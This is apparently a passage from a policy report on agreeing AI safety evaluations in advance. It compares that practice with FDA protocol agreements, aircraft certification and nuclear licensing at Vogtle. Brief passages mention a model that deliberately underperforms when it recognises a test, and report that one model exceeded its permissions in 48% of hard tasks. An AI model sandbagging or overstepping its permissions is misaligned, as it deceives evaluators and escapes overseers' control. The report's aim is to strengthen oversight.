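4. The testers first spend at least 200 hours improving their prompts and tools on separate practice exercises. They then try the set-up on a specialised hacking model that is known to solve 30 of the 60. If it now solves fewer than 27, they must improve the set-up before testing the new model.
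5. The testers rerun a crashed attempt once. If an exercise has no usable attempts, it counts as solved.
6. Only a person who has not seen the model's results may remove a faulty exercise. A sealed reserve exercise replaces it.
7. If the model solves nine exercises or fewer, the inability argument passes for this risk. If it solves 10 to 42, the developer must argue from safeguards. If it solves 43 or more, the reviewer begins a full review.
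8. The developer gives the reviewer the records of every run on these exercises, including abandoned ones.
9. A pass settles this claim only. A serious finding from any other test can still stop the release.

The limit is nine rather than 15, which is 25% of 60, because nine is the highest limit that keeps the risk of a wrong pass under 5%. A model whose true rate was exactly 25% would solve nine or fewer about 4.5% of the time, and ten or fewer about 8.6% of the time. The model that scored 15% in the earlier example solved exactly nine, so it only just passes.

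The developer could also fail by bad luck. A model with a true rate of 10% would pass 93% of the time, but one with a true rate of 15% would pass only 59% of the time. If the developer ran 240 exercises instead of 60, the pass mark would rise to 48, or 20%, and the model with the 15% rate would pass more than 95% of the time. A larger test therefore helps the developer here, whereas a smaller one helps under the ordinary rule of "no significant difference".

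These percentages are calculated as if the exercises were independent, but they won't be entirely. If many of them depend on the same skill, the reviewer should ask for more exercises or a lower pass mark. The calculation also doesn't show whether 25% is the right limit, or whether finding hidden text on a practice computer resembles breaking into a water company. The reviewer has to be satisfied about both before accepting the criterion. The hacking model in the fourth clause would expose a broken tool or a poor prompt, but not a new model that deliberately performs badly when it recognises a test.

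## Meetings and binding agreements with the US drug and device regulator

Even a carefully written pass criterion is of little use to a developer if the reviewer can change its mind after the tests. American drug companies have had some legal protection against this since 1997. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and many medical devices in the United States, can agree to the design of a trial before it starts, and the law limits its freedom to back out. The FDA also gives a lot of advice without this guarantee.

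### Meetings and written questions

Drug companies usually test a new drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 is mainly a test of safety, phase 2 is used to find the right dose and early signs that the drug works, and phase 3 is the large, expensive trials on which approval mostly depends. After finishing phase 2, a company can ask the FDA for feedback on its phase 3 plans.

The FDA (2026) recognises six types of formal meeting with drug companies, each with its own deadlines. It aims to meet within 30 days of a request if a company's whole programme has stalled, within 50 days for a narrow question, and within 70 days for an end-of-phase-2 meeting. For this last type, the company sends its results so far and describes its planned trials, including the patients, doses, outcomes and main analyses. The company should generally ask no more than ten questions, counting sub-questions. The FDA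 sends draft answers at least five days before the meeting, and the company can cancel if these are clear enough.

Nobody may record the meeting. The FDA sends minutes within 30 days, and these are the official record. A company that disagrees with them has to object in writing.

Medical device makers can get FDA feedback through the Q-Submission programme. Its main form is the Pre-Submission, in which a company asks specific questions about planned tests, such as cybersecurity tests, before it applies to sell the device. The FDA aims to answer in writing within 70 days, and the company can also request a meeting. For these meetings, the company drafts the minutes and the FDA checks them.

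A Pre-Submission does not bind either side. According to the FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025), a company may ignore the advice, though it should explain why in its application. The FDA may raise new questions once it sees the whole application or if new information has appeared. It also will not use a Pre-Submission to review test data early. The FDA believes these exchanges probably make reviews more efficient but gives no figures.

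A government AI institute could offer the same service without any new law, and a limit of ten questions would suit an organisation with few specialists. The developer would find out early if, for example, the reviewer distrusts simulated targets, but would have no assurance that the reviewer would hold the same view at release.

### How a Special Protocol Assessment works

A drug company can ask the regulator for a Special Protocol Assessment. If the request succeeds, the two reach a binding agreement on the critical parts of a study's design, and the law sets out the grounds for withdrawing it.

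The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) lists the studies that qualify. The most important are trials that will provide the main evidence that a drug works. Companies can also submit studies comparing a near-copy of a biological drug with the original, tests of a drug's shelf life, animal tests of whether it causes cancer, and animal trials of treatments for hazards such as nerve agents, to which researchers cannot ethically expose people. A clinical trial that has already started does not qualify.

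The procedure has four steps:

1. The company normally meets the FDA to discuss the trial and its place in the development of the drug.
2. It submits one complete protocol, which covers who can take part, the dose, the comparison treatment, the outcomes, the statistical analysis and what to do about missing data. It adds specific questions and points out anything unusual in the design.
3. The FDA has 45 days to reply. It can take longer if it needs outside experts. If the company sends revisions that nobody asked for, the FDA ordinarily treats the request as withdrawn, and a revised protocol starts a new 45 days.
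4. The FDA sends a letter that either records an agreement or explains why there is none. A company without an agreement can revise the protocol, ask for a meeting or run the trial anyway, and the FDA will judge the results on their merits.

An agreement covers elements such as the entry criteria, dose, outcomes and planned analyses. It does not mean that the FDA has checked every detail, or that one successful trial will be enough. The FDA must still weigh the whole application, including anything it learns about side effects, so it can refuse approval without breaking the agreement even after the agreed trial succeeds.

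### When the FDA may withdraw

Under the U.S. Code (2020), an agreement can change after testing begins only if the company consents in writing or the director of the reviewing division decides that a major scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged since testing began.

The FDA's examples of such an issue are data suggesting that the agreed outcome matters less to patients than expected, a safety problem with the drug or similar drugs, a major change in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease, and false or missing information in the company's request. A company also loses the protection if it departs from the protocol in an important way without permission.

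Under the FDA's guidance, these grounds also include "a reevaluation or improved understanding" of what scientists already know, so the agency could withdraw after reconsidering old evidence. The company's protection is mostly procedural. The director must give written reasons and offer a meeting before deciding, and must offer another meeting afterwards. The company can then appeal to more senior officials. An AI agreement could set narrower grounds, but that might force a reviewer to honour a test it no longer trusts.

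The FDA has not always been comfortable promising this much. *FDA Says "Agreement" Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail* (Pink Sheet, 2009) reported that the next renewal of the programme could play down the idea of an "agreement". The statute and the 2018 guidance still use the word.

### Amarin's successful trial and the withdrawn agreement

The drug company Amarin signed one of these agreements in July 2009. Its drug, Vascepa, is a purified omega-3 fatty acid from fish oil that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. People with high triglycerides have more heart attacks and strokes, and Amarin wanted to sell Vascepa to patients whose triglycerides stayed high on statins, the standard cholesterol drugs.

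Showing that Amarin's drug Vascepa prevented heart attacks would take thousands of patients and several years. The FDA agreed to a quicker trial, ANCHOR, which measured the change in triglycerides over 12 weeks. Triglycerides were a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Before Amarin could apply on the basis of ANCHOR, the FDA required it to enrol at least half the patients for REDUCE-IT, the longer trial of whether the drug prevented heart attacks. By Amarin's account, meeting this condition cost more than $100 million and took over 16 months.

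ANCHOR met every target in the agreement. Vascepa lowered patients' triglycerides by 21.5% compared with a placebo. Amarin applied for approval in February 2013.

By then the FDA had begun to doubt the surrogate. *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015), a sworn statement from the head of the FDA office responsible, describes three large trials of other drugs in patients already taking statins. ACCORD-Lipid, published in March 2010, tested fenofibrate. AIM-HIGH, published in December 2011, and HPS2-THRIVE, whose results came out in March 2013, tested niacin and together included more than 29,000 patients. Each drug lowered triglycerides, but none of the trials showed that adding it to a statin prevented heart attacks and similar events.

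In October 2013 the FDA consulted a panel of outside experts. The panel accepted that Vascepa lowered triglycerides but was not convinced that this would help patients much, and voted nine to two to wait for the results of REDUCE-IT (NEJM, 2013). Thirteen days later the FDA withdrew the agreement. BioSpace's *Amarin Corporation PLC Takes Another Fall As FDA Won’t Reinstate SPA* reported that the FDA refused to restore it because the agency thought Amarin's evidence justified only testing whether the drug prevented heart attacks, which REDUCE-IT was already doing. Further appeals failed, and the FDA turned down the application in April 2015.

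Amarin had a strong complaint, because it had run the trial as agreed and the trial had succeeded. The disappointing trials had tested different drugs, whereas JELIS, a Japanese trial of the fatty acid in Vascepa, had found 19% fewer major coronary events. And when the two sides amended the ANCHOR agreement in May 2010, two months after the ACCORD-Lipid results, they kept triglycerides as the main measure.

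The FDA could answer that it had never disputed ANCHOR's result. It objected that lowering triglycerides no longer seemed a good enough reason to expect fewer heart attacks, which is close to the first example in its guidance. It applied the same reasoning to Amarin's competitors, removing use alongside statins from the labels of Niaspan and Trilipix. Rosebraugh also gives reasons to discount JELIS. Doctors and patients knew who was taking the drug, and the clearest benefit was in unstable angina, a diagnosis that depends partly on judgement. Triglycerides in the two groups also differed by only about five percentage points, too little to easily explain a 19% fall in coronary events.

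In REDUCE-IT, a trial of 8,179 patients, 17.2% of those on Vascepa had a heart attack, a stroke or another of the events the trial counted, compared with 22.0% of those on placebo, according to *The Road to Approval*. In December 2019 the FDA approved Vascepa to reduce the risk of such events (FDA, 2019).

Vascepa reduced cardiovascular risk, as Amarin had expected, but the FDA seems to have been right not to accept lower triglycerides as a surrogate for that benefit. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a review of recent American advice on blood fats, points out that the benefit was larger than the modest fall in triglycerides would predict, and cautions against expecting it from triglyceride-lowering drugs in general. When it approved Vascepa, the FDA acknowledged that it did not fully understand how the drug worked, according to AJMC's *FDA approves Vascepa as addon therapy to reduce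 CV risk*. The size of the benefit is also in some doubt. *The challenge of choosing in cardiovascular risk management* calls the mineral oil placebo in REDUCE-IT a poor choice that makes the result harder to interpret.

If the FDA had honoured the ANCHOR agreement, patients might have had an approved treatment about six years sooner. But in 2013 the FDA did not know how REDUCE-IT would turn out, and niacin had improved the same surrogate measure as Vascepa without helping patients.

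REDUCE-IT had its own Special Protocol Assessment, signed in August 2011, and the trial led to approval. The regulator withdrew the ANCHOR agreement, which assumed that triglycerides predict heart attacks, strokes and deaths, after other trials showed that they were a poor guide to those events. Those findings could not invalidate the REDUCE-IT agreement because REDUCE-IT counted the events directly.

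Most AI evaluations, like ANCHOR, measure a substitute for the outcome of interest. Capture-the-flag exercises stand in for an attack on a water company, and nobody can run the equivalent of REDUCE-IT, which would mean giving the model to attackers and counting the successful attacks. An agreement on such a test should state the assumption behind it and the evidence that would overturn that assumption. For example, it might assume that a model which fails these exercises could not guide a novice through a real attack. With such a clause, Amarin would still have lost its agreement, but it would have known from 2009 which trials could end it.

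### How often the FDA withdraws

Withdrawals are rare, at about one in a hundred agreements. The FDA counts more than 1,000 agreements on drugs between 1997 and 2016 and says it rescinded less than 1% of them. Rosebraugh reports ten withdrawals among roughly 1,000 agreements, but over only seven years. Both counts can be right only if the FDA signed nearly all the agreements in the later part of the period.

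The FDA takes the low withdrawal rate as a sign that it reviews protocols carefully and treats withdrawal seriously. That may be true, but the rate also includes trials that failed, where nobody had a reason to break the agreement because there was no success for the FDA to disregard. If 300 of the 1,000 trials had succeeded (an invented figure) and included all ten withdrawals, a company with a good result would have faced a withdrawal risk of about 3%, three times the overall rate.

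These counts also do not show whether agreements get drugs approved more often or sooner. Comparing approval rates for trials with and without an agreement would not answer this, because companies choose whether to apply. A company with an unusual trial design has more reason to apply, and its drug may be riskier from the start, while a company with a conventional design may prefer not to wait the 45 days. A useful study would match trials by disease, type of outcome and company size, and would count the time spent negotiating before the trial as well as the time saved afterwards. It should also include requests that ended without agreement, since a company that drops a bad design after a refusal may gain more than a company whose good design the FDA accepts.

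### Proposals to review AI as the FDA reviews drugs

Several organisations have looked to the FDA as a model for regulating AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should have to prove them safe to a regulator and pass approval gates before reaching the market, much as makers of novel high-risk medical devices do. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, thought in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that FDA-style rules would suit some parts of the AI industry better than others, and that much of the value of the drug system lies in the information it forces companies to produce.

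Two proposals from 2026 are closer to a Special Protocol Assessment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint includes approval of evaluation methods, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend review of uplift-study plans. The second is closer to the FDA's process because it involves reviewing the plan for a single study, and the FDA assesses one protocol at a time.

Drug companies want the FDA's agreement because the FDA can keep their products off the market. A reviewer without that power has less to offer an AI developer, although a public statement that the model passed a test agreed in advance could still be worth having.

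### A drug stays the same, but a model changes

A company that asks for a Special Protocol Assessment has usually already chosen its molecule and given it to patients in earlier trials. It intends to sell the same substance it tests in phase 3. An AI developer who seeks agreement before training does not yet have a model to show the reviewer, and the model will keep changing until release, sometimes because the developer is fixing a fault the tests have just revealed.

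Some drug trials rely on a diagnostic device to choose the patients or measure the outcome. If a change to that device partway through the trial makes the results harder to interpret, the FDA may withdraw its agreement. A reviewer who applied this rule to AI might withdraw whenever a developer retrained its model, even if the retraining made the model safer.

If the developer waited to seek agreement until its model was nearly finished, as drug companies do, it would lose most of the time that early agreement is meant to save. At the FDA's pace, 70 days for a meeting and then 45 for the protocol would take nearly four months. That is as long as some training runs and far longer than the few weeks that outside testers usually get.

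A better solution is to attach the agreement to the test rather than to the model. The developer and reviewer agree on the tasks, the scoring and the limit, and the developer must run the whole test on whichever version it wants to release. Drug companies cannot work this way because a new phase 3 trial can take years. For example, REDUCE-IT followed its patients for a median of 4.9 years. An automated test of an AI model takes days or weeks, so repeating it after each round of training is inconvenient but manageable. Human uplift studies are harder to repeat, so the developer and reviewer would have to decide how large a change to the model requires a new one.

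This also makes withdrawal less damaging. When the FDA lost confidence in triglycerides, Amarin had to wait years for other evidence. An AI developer whose agreed test proved misleading might need a month or two to design and run a better one, if someone knew how to build it.

Drug regulation is a weaker precedent for agreements about safety. Most Special Protocol Assessments for clinical trials concern whether a drug works, and the FDA decides whether the drug is safe enough after reviewing everything the company has submitted. An advance agreement on an AI model would usually concern safety.

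Animal cancer tests are a closer match to AI evaluations, because in both cases the company hopes to find nothing. The FDA sends the protocols for these tests to a standing committee of specialists, which makes the final decision. If the committee disagrees with a design but has enough data to suggest a better one, it can propose changes, and a company that adopts them has the committee's agreement. Because the committee reviews every company's cancer tests, it can learn which designs tend to miss tumours and hold all companies to the same standard. AI institutes could set up a similar committee for tests of biological or cyber risk, because a reviewer who sees only one company's plans may not notice that its tasks are unusually easy.

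A drug trial also tests one use in one group of patients, and the FDA accepts only one protocol per request. A general-purpose model has many uses, so a full safety case would need perhaps dozens of templates like the one for novices attacking water companies, each with its own tasks, limits and experts. Because so few people are qualified to review them, developers and reviewers would do better to begin with a handful of risks they already have trusted tests for.

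## Settling the rules first in aircraft and nuclear licensing

The FDA agrees to drug trials one protocol at a time, but a new airliner or nuclear reactor has to meet hundreds of requirements. Aircraft and nuclear regulators settle those requirements with the company first, then spend years checking that the aircraft or reactor meets them. *Certified Safe*, the proposal for approving AI models in stages, borrows from the aircraft system.

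### How an aircraft design gets its certificate

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft, engine or propeller design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues them in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, under broadly similar rules.

The manufacturer applies early, and an application for an aircraft needs little more than a three-view drawing and some preliminary data (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The aircraft normally has to meet the safety rules in force on the date of the application (eCFR, *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations*, 2026). Those rules, plus any that the FAA adds for the particular design, make up the certification basis. If the FAA later tightens its general rules, the manufacturer can usually continue under the old ones, though rules on noise, emissions and some safety improvements have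 their own dates.

When the general rules don't deal adequately with a new feature, the FAA writes special conditions, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a special condition?* defines as a regulation for one particular design. They must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. For example, Cranfield Aerospace wanted to fit a Cessna business jet with winglets and a system that automatically reduces the load on the wings. *Special Conditions*, an FAA public notice, proposed extra rules for this combination, in which the strength of the wing depends partly on a system that could fail. Special conditions can also apply to later aircraft. *Airworthiness standards*, an FAA notice about a small jet called the Javelin, extends its conditions to any later model on the same certificate with the same unusual feature.

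EASA can also add special conditions when experience with similar aircraft has revealed a danger, even if nothing about the design is new. AI reviewers would need the same power, since people often discover what a model can do only after its release.

When a question is new or the FAA and the manufacturer disagree, the FAA opens an issue paper, which records the problem, each side's position and eventually the conclusion. One of the first issue papers on a project usually records the certification basis. EASA keeps similar records, called certification review items.

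The two sides also need to agree on how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, which is called the means of compliance. For example, the structure of a large aeroplane must support one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds. A manufacturer might show this by bending a full-size wing. It may rely on calculation alone only if experience has shown the calculation to be reliable for that kind of structure. An AI developer who wanted to forecast a dangerous ability instead of testing for it would struggle to meet that condition, because such forecasts have little track record.

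The certification plan lists the rules, the means of compliance for each, the schedule and the people who will check the results. It is close to an evaluation plan for the whole aircraft. EASA uses the manufacturer's plan to decide which parts to examine itself. It considers how new and complex each part is, how serious a failure would be and how well the manufacturer has performed before.

Finally, the manufacturer runs the tests and the FAA decides, rule by rule, whether the design complies. The FAA leaves many of these decisions to manufacturers' own employees acting on its behalf, which drew heavy criticism after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA refuses a certificate if it finds a feature that makes the aircraft unsafe, even if the aircraft meets every rule.

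Keeping the rule separate from the means of compliance would be useful in AI. A developer and a reviewer could agree that a model must not enable novices to attack a water company as effectively as apprentices can, and separately agree to use 60 hacking exercises to show that the model meets this rule. If someone then published the solutions, they would have to replace the exercises but could keep the rule.

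### A time limit on old rules

Fixing the rules at the start would let a manufacturer apply, spend 20 years on the design and then sell a new aircraft built to outdated standards. To prevent this, US regulations make an application expire after five years for a transport aircraft (the category that includes airliners) and three years for other types. The FAA can allow more time only if the manufacturer shows, when it applies, that the product needs it.

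A manufacturer that misses the deadline can apply again and meet the rules in force on the new application date. Or it can extend the old application and meet the rules in force on a new date it chooses, which can be no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate, or three years for the other types.

Suppose a company applied to certify an airliner in March 2020, so its application ran until March 2025. If it extends the application and gets its certificate in September 2026, it has to meet the rules as they stood in September 2021 or later. The certificate is 18 months late, so the rules move forward by 18 months, not all the way to 2026. But each further delay makes the earliest permitted date later, so a company that expects more delays may prefer to reapply and know which rules it faces.

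The regulations also limit cherry-picking. A manufacturer may choose to follow a newer rule, but must then follow any other new rule that the FAA finds directly related.

An AI agreement could work the same way with a much shorter time limit. Suppose the limit is six months and the two sides sign on 1 January. If the release slips from the end of June to 1 September, the developer would have to use the reviewer's standard tests and limits as they stood on 1 March (six months before release) or later. A developer who wanted a new, easier scoring rule would also have to take the harder exercises that came with it. The reviewer would need to keep a dated set of standard tests, which aviation regulators have in their rulebooks and AI reviewers mostly lack. Without one, the two sides would have to renegotiate when an agreement expired.

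A time limit also doesn't fix a rule that turns out to be bad in its first month, but aviation regulators have other powers for that. For example, one set of provisions in the eCFR required companies to review the safety of fuel tanks on already certified designs and gave them 18 months to develop any changes needed.

### Fixing the tests in a reactor's licence

Under the older American system, a company obtained a permit to build a nuclear plant and then a licence to operate it. The company could spend billions on a plant and then wait while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the plant's opponents argued about whether it was safe to run. In 1989 the NRC introduced an alternative, 10 CFR Part 52, under which one combined licence covers both steps.

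The combined licence contains a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, or ITAAC. Each entry contains a claim about the design, what the company must do to verify it and what result counts as success. By law, the whole list must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, in line with its licence and the regulations. The company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets every criterion.

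The Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first to go through the whole process. When the NRC licensed its Units 3 and 4 in February 2012, Unit 3 had 875 ITAAC. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, 819 of them came from the AP1000 reactor's standard design and 56 were specific to the site. The company closed them during construction, sending the NRC a notice for each that explained what it had done and how the result met the criterion. NRC staff read every notice and rejected those that lacked enough information, but inspected only a sample of the work.

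A closed item reopened if new information undermined the company's notice or an engineering change altered the basis for it. The company then had to send another notice showing that the plant still met the criterion, which it did for three items on Unit 3. NRC-approved guidance called for an informal warning within seven days of discovering such a problem, or within 24 hours once the company had declared the whole list complete.

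The NRC's final review of Unit 3 took five days. The company reported on 29 July 2022 that it had completed every item, and the NRC made its finding on 3 August. The review of Unit 4 took eight days the following summer. *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024) concludes that the process met its goal of avoiding unnecessary delay once a plant is built.

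A reviewer of AI models would welcome five days, but the work behind them took ten years. In the presentation *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, Roberts, the company's ITAAC manager, counts 143,000 NRC inspection hours on the two units by mid-2022. At 1,800 hours a year, that is about 80 years of work for one person. The units were also very late, with original operating dates of 2016 and 2017 according to ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays*. Nist and Lopez-Santiago find that the NRC did not cause unnecessary delays. They are judging their own agency, but the main contractor's bankruptcy is sufficient reason to believe that much of the trouble had other causes.

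The NRC had expected to spend 15,000 hours directly inspecting ITAAC work on each unit, but it spent about 19,400 on Unit 3 and 10,200 on Unit 4. Some of the drop probably came from practice, since the same inspectors had already inspected the same design on Unit 3. But the NRC also decided in 2019 that it had been planning more inspections than it needed, so practice doesn't explain all of the drop.

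### How the wording failed at Vogtle

ITAAC are legal requirements, so the company had to satisfy them as written even when the wording was impractical. One required a test using nitrogen. The plant's nitrogen system wasn't finished, and compressed air would have worked just as well, but the company had to apply for a licence amendment and an exemption before it could use air. It needed another amendment for a requirement to inspect certain cables in their final position before loading the fuel, because workers could put the cables in that position only after the fuel was loaded.

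In a third case, the coating inside the containment building had to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot, and one batch came out at 99.88. The company had to write a report justifying its use, which the NRC then had to review. Nist and Lopez-Santiago suggest allowing a range around such numbers. This batch would then have passed, but a range only moves the limit, and another batch would eventually fall just below the new one. It would be more useful to agree beforehand on what happens after a near miss.

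Near misses are harder to excuse in AI. An engineer can analyse whether a slightly lighter coating will still do its job, but if a model solves ten of 60 hacking exercises when the limit is nine, nobody can calculate whether the tenth matters. The developer and reviewer could agree to follow a near miss with a larger set of new exercises that has its own limit, keeping the overall risk of wrongly passing a model below 5%.

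Other items were too vague. Several tests had to take place under "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, but the licence didn't define the term. Testing one set of valves at full operating conditions would have put the plant through a violent change of pressure. The company thought it had to show that the barriers controlling entry to the site were in the right place, while the NRC wanted it to show that they worked.

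The NRC had tried to catch such disagreements early. It reviewed the company's plans for unfinished items, though it wasn't required to, and this settled most questions before anyone ran a test. It missed the dispute about the barriers because the plan described the work too loosely. The two sides did better with rehearsals, in which they talked through a task step by step or tried out the paperwork on an example. An AI developer could rehearse by carrying out the whole evaluation plan on an older model, through to the final report, while the reviewer looked for places where the two sides read the plan differently.

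The lesson of the nitrogen test, that a plan should specify only what matters, is harder to apply to AI. Engineers know that air and nitrogen will behave alike in that test, but with a language model, changing the test method can change the score greatly, as outside researchers found when they repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests. An AI evaluation plan therefore has to specify more details and will need more amendments. Roberts counts 215 approved amendments, exemptions and similar changes for the Vogtle project's two units over ten years. Some of these merged or removed duplicate ITAAC and cut Unit 3's list from 875 to 398.

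Inspections would have been necessary even with good wording. The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021) reported preliminary findings at Unit 3 above green, the lowest grade of seriousness. The problems involved electrical cables, and the company said it had already found and reported them. In June 2022, five weeks before the company declared the list complete, NRC inspectors found that it had failed to keep the required one-inch gap between cables serving several valves. They rated the fault as having very low safety significance, but they found it by checking the work. A reviewer who relied only on an AI developer's summary of its results could easily miss an equivalent fault, such as a tool that had stopped working halfway through a test.

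### Approving a process instead of a finished design

Most of Vogtle's ITAAC verified that the company had built the plant to a design the NRC had already judged safe. But when the NRC began reviewing standard designs under Part 52, manufacturers did not always have a complete design. *Use of Design Acceptance Criteria During 10 CFR Part 52 Design Certification* (Taylor, 1992) gives two reasons. Some technologies were changing so quickly that it would be unwise to settle their details many years before anyone built a plant. In other areas, such as the stresses on pipes, the final calculation depended on parts that nobody had yet bought.

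The NRC addressed this with design acceptance criteria, a special kind of ITAAC. The manufacturer left part of the design unfinished, and the NRC approved the limits, methods and procedures the eventual owner would have to follow to finish it. The criteria had to be objective, and detailed enough for the NRC to conclude that any design meeting them would be safe.

For pipes, the NRC would approve a method of calculating stress and check it on sample cases. The plant's owner would later apply the method to the real pipes, and the NRC would review the results. The control room needed a looser approach. The NRC would fix a minimum set of alarms, displays and controls, then set criteria for each stage of designing the rest. The first criteria would cover the design team's qualifications and its procedures for analysing operators' tasks, and later ones would cover trials with people at the controls.

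Agreeing a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet poses a similar problem. A branching argument template covers the different levels of ability the model might have, while design acceptance criteria define how to finish the parts that nobody can specify at the start.

The criteria were easiest to write where technology was changing least. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of experts that advises the NRC, reviewed the first four sets for a General Electric reactor. According to its *Interim Report on the Use of Design Acceptance Criteria* (1992), NRC staff thought the criteria for piping and radiation protection were nearly complete. The committee found those for the control room and the digital control systems too undeveloped to give an opinion on. Engineers already knew how to calculate the stress on a pipe and were only missing some numbers, but they were still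 working out how to show that a digital control system was safe.

The committee and the Commission also argued about how much a complete design would help. In the NRC's *Periodic Meeting with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (1992), an unofficial transcript, the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, doubted that it would help much with software. He said you need the actual software to test, because you can't see all the traps by reading flow charts and code. Charles Wylie, who had designed power plants for 35 years, replied that for fires, floods and broken pipes he needed to see where the equipment was. His colleague Carlyle Michelson thought designers could do perhaps 95% of the work before they needed details of the parts they would buy.

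Both sides seem right about their own examples. A trained model is much more like Selin's software than Wylie's pipes, and it is even harder to read than ordinary code. A reviewer would therefore learn little by waiting for a more detailed description of the model. This makes it more reasonable to agree the tests early, but it also makes testing the finished model essential.

### The criticism and the NRC's reply

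The ACRS had supported design acceptance criteria for limited use, but became more dissatisfied as their use spread. By October 1992 it thought that General Electric and the NRC staff were overstating the argument about fast-changing technology. In *Closure of Design Acceptance Criteria for New Reactors* (2010), it set out its complaints about digital control systems in particular.

Its best example was a criterion that called for an analysis of how a protection system might fail. To pass, the owner needed only a report concluding that the analysis had been completed successfully. There was no standard for how good the analysis had to be. An AI developer's promise to have outsiders test its model and write a report would have the same flaw unless the developer also specified what the testers had to find.

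The committee also argued that following a good process doesn't guarantee a good design. Digital controls affect nearly all the equipment in a plant, so parts that look safe separately can interact in ways that appear only in the complete system. Deciding whether an owner had met such criteria would take expert judgement, and the committee wanted to make its own assessment in addition to the staff's.

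In the NRC's *Response to Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Letter* (2010), the staff agreed that experts should do the checking and described a trial in Texas that paired experts with inspectors. But they defended the criteria, arguing that a criterion might seem to lack detail on its own, but the NRC had also relied on technical reports and other design documents when it judged the design safe. They added that digital systems would change during a plant's life, so it made sense to fix what the systems had to do and let the equipment improve.

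But the staff conceded that some designs were so interconnected, and relied so heavily on software to protect their backup systems, that the NRC would need a more complete design before it could call them safe. The committee welcomed this, but *Response to the October 7, 2010, EDO Letter* (Abdel-Khalik, 2010), written by its chairman, still called for independent assessment of at least the first few cases, since nobody had yet completed the process for any plant.

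The concession counts heavily against approving an AI model based on its training process, because all of a model's abilities share the same weights, which makes it highly interconnected. Process criteria make more sense for the work around the model. Before anyone knows what safeguards the model will have, a reviewer could approve how the developer will choose its red team or respond to a newly discovered jailbreak, though the reviewer would still have to test the safeguards.

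### What could carry over to a trained model

The biggest difference is that the NRC can judge most of a reactor's safety from the design, using physics and decades of knowledge about how pipes break and fires spread. ITAAC then mainly confirm that the company built what it had promised. An AI developer has no design that a reviewer could judge safe before training. The tests at the end therefore have to show what the developer has made as well as whether it is acceptable, and they should be given more than five days.

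Closing items one by one also depends on a plant having separate parts. Replacing a pump doesn't change the gates at the entrance. Further training can change any of a model's abilities, including ones the developer wasn't trying to affect, so a good result on a checkpoint can't close an item for the finished model. Tests of people, tools and procedures can close early, provided the developer reports any change that might reopen them, as Vogtle's owner had to. For the invented template about attacks on water companies, the list might look like this:

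| Item | Earliest it can close | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' and apprentices' scores on the exercises | Before training ends | An error in the study, or exercises that need replacing |
| Test set-up solves at least 27 exercises with the known hacking model | Before training ends | A change to the tools or prompts |
| Staff close a hole within seven days in a drill | Before training ends | A change to the response team or its procedure |
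| New model's score on the 60 exercises | On the version for release | Any further training |
| Red team needs at least 100 hours to get past the safeguards | On the version for release | A change to the model or its safeguards |

The first three items could take months, especially the study of human performance, so closing them early would save a lot of time. The last two contain most of the information about whether this particular model is dangerous.

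## How agreed evaluations go out of date

A test of a frontier model can lose its value within months, whereas the FAA can certify an airliner under rules that are five years old. If a developer and a reviewer agree on a test before training, it may no longer measure the risk by the time the model is released. Continuing to use such a test is called lock-in.

### Four ways a test stops measuring the risk

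The most obvious way an agreed evaluation goes out of date is saturation, when models become too good at the test. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The next model could be far better at hacking and still score 100% on ExploitBench.

A ceiling score can also leave a reviewer unsure what to conclude. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new safety policy in February, it said its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either.

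Agreed tests can also miss a danger that nobody thought to test for, even if the tests themselves still work well. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did so in this test. A reviewer who had agreed a plan for Astra before the incident would probably not have asked for this test.

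Better elicitation can make an old result misleading even if the model hasn't changed. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought its models were too far below its thresholds for this to matter. But a model just below a threshold could pass such a test and then exceed the threshold once someone used those techniques.

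Finally, the link between the test and the harm can prove wrong, as it did when the FDA stopped accepting lower triglycerides as evidence for Amarin's drug. The agreed test was too lenient in that case, but a test can also be too strict. In 2023 Anthropic decided that early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own should trigger stronger safeguards. A year later it concluded that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify those safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead.

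Reviewers can tell from the scores when a test has hit its ceiling, and can check for better elicitation by rerunning the test with new tools. They can't detect a new threat or a broken link from the scores, so someone has to look for evidence outside the plan.

### How far ahead a test can be agreed

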